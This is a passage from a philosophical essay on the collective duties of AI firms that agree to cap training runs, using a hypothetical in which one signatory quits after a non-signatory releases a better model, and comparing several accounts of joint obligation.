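Verification matters because reasonable doubt about the others is half of the excuse that Aas allows. If inspectors can see how much computing power every firm is using for training, each firm has much less reason to doubt the others. Published safety policies don't provide this assurance, since a firm can follow its policy on released models while racing in secret. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which one outside auditor tests every firm's models, and all the firms pause related work if a result is dangerous. He thinks the scheme could still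 count as a restriction on output, but that an independent auditor using objective tests would improve the firms' legal position.

The accounts suggest different rules for leaving. Gilbert's rule that no firm may leave without the others' agreement would give each firm confidence that the rest will stay. But if changing the limit also requires everyone's agreement, one firm can keep a bad limit in place indefinitely, and de Haan would deny that such a group is fit to bear duties at all. A sensible compromise is to let a majority change the limit and let any firm leave after a notice period. That period should be long enough for the others to respond before the departing firm has gained much, and the departing firm should have to show them the evidence behind its decision.

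A company that reaches the frontier should get a vote on the same terms as the founders as soon as they expect it to follow the agreement's rules. On Cripps's account, a company joins the group when its conduct begins to affect the outcome, whether or not it has signed anything. Collins would add that it can't share in a collective's duties until it has a role in the decisions.

### A firm that quits

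Four hypothetical firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dale, have signed an agreement that limits the size of their training runs and has no terms for leaving. A fifth firm, Elm, which never signed, releases a model that is clearly better than anything the four have. The next morning Alder announces that it is no longer bound by the limit and starts a much larger run.

Gilbert would say that Alder owes it to Birch, Cedar and Dale to keep to the limit until they release it. Elm's progress might give Alder an excellent reason to want to leave, even a moral one, but that doesn't cancel what it owes. Alder should have asked the other three to release it, and they might well have agreed. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar doubt Gilbert's rule, but that doesn't help Alder, because they make an exception for promises. On Gilbert's account, Alder owes nothing to Elm, which was never a party. Nor does it owe anything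 of this kind to the bus driver in Lima, so she can't complain as a party to the agreement could.

Cripps would start with the bus driver, because the duty exists to protect people like her and was not created by the signatures. Alder needed the other firms' restraint before it signed and still needs it after leaving. Elm needs it too. Cripps would probably want Alder first to try to bring Elm under the limit, or to get a government to do so. Whether Alder must also hold back in the meantime depends on how much danger that would avert and how much Alder would lose. Three of its rivals are still holding back, so it can't object that it would be slowing down alone. If Alder does go ahead, it owes the public more direct protection than before and shares responsibility for whatever the renewed race leads to.

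For Collins, what Alder owed depends largely on how the four firms had been running the agreement. If they met regularly to set the limit and each was committed to accepting the result, they were a collective with a duty of its own. Alder then had a duty to argue within the group for a higher limit, or for approaching Elm, but it left instead. It presumably owed this to the people the collective was meant to protect. If the four had signed a document and never met again, they had no collective duty for Alder to breach. Alder would still have an individual duty, even after leaving the agreement, to respond to the other firms, including Elm, with a view to getting the danger under control.

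Blomberg and Petersson would ask which group Alder should have had in mind as "we". All five firms could hold back, and if each can see this, the five have a duty to do so even though Elm is unwilling. But it doesn't follow that Alder must stay under the limit while Elm races, so Alder could be within its rights when it quits and still belong to a group that is failing in its duty.

The four signatories are also a group, and they can ask what they should do together about Elm. The best response may be to keep the limit, so that one firm is racing instead of five, or to raise it together and spend more on testing. In either case the four hold the duty jointly, and its purpose is to protect the people a disaster would harm, not to honor Alder's agreement with Birch, Cedar and Dale. Blomberg and Petersson don't require Alder to have raised the question with the others, but if it never did, it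 can't know whether leaving was the best that the four could have done.
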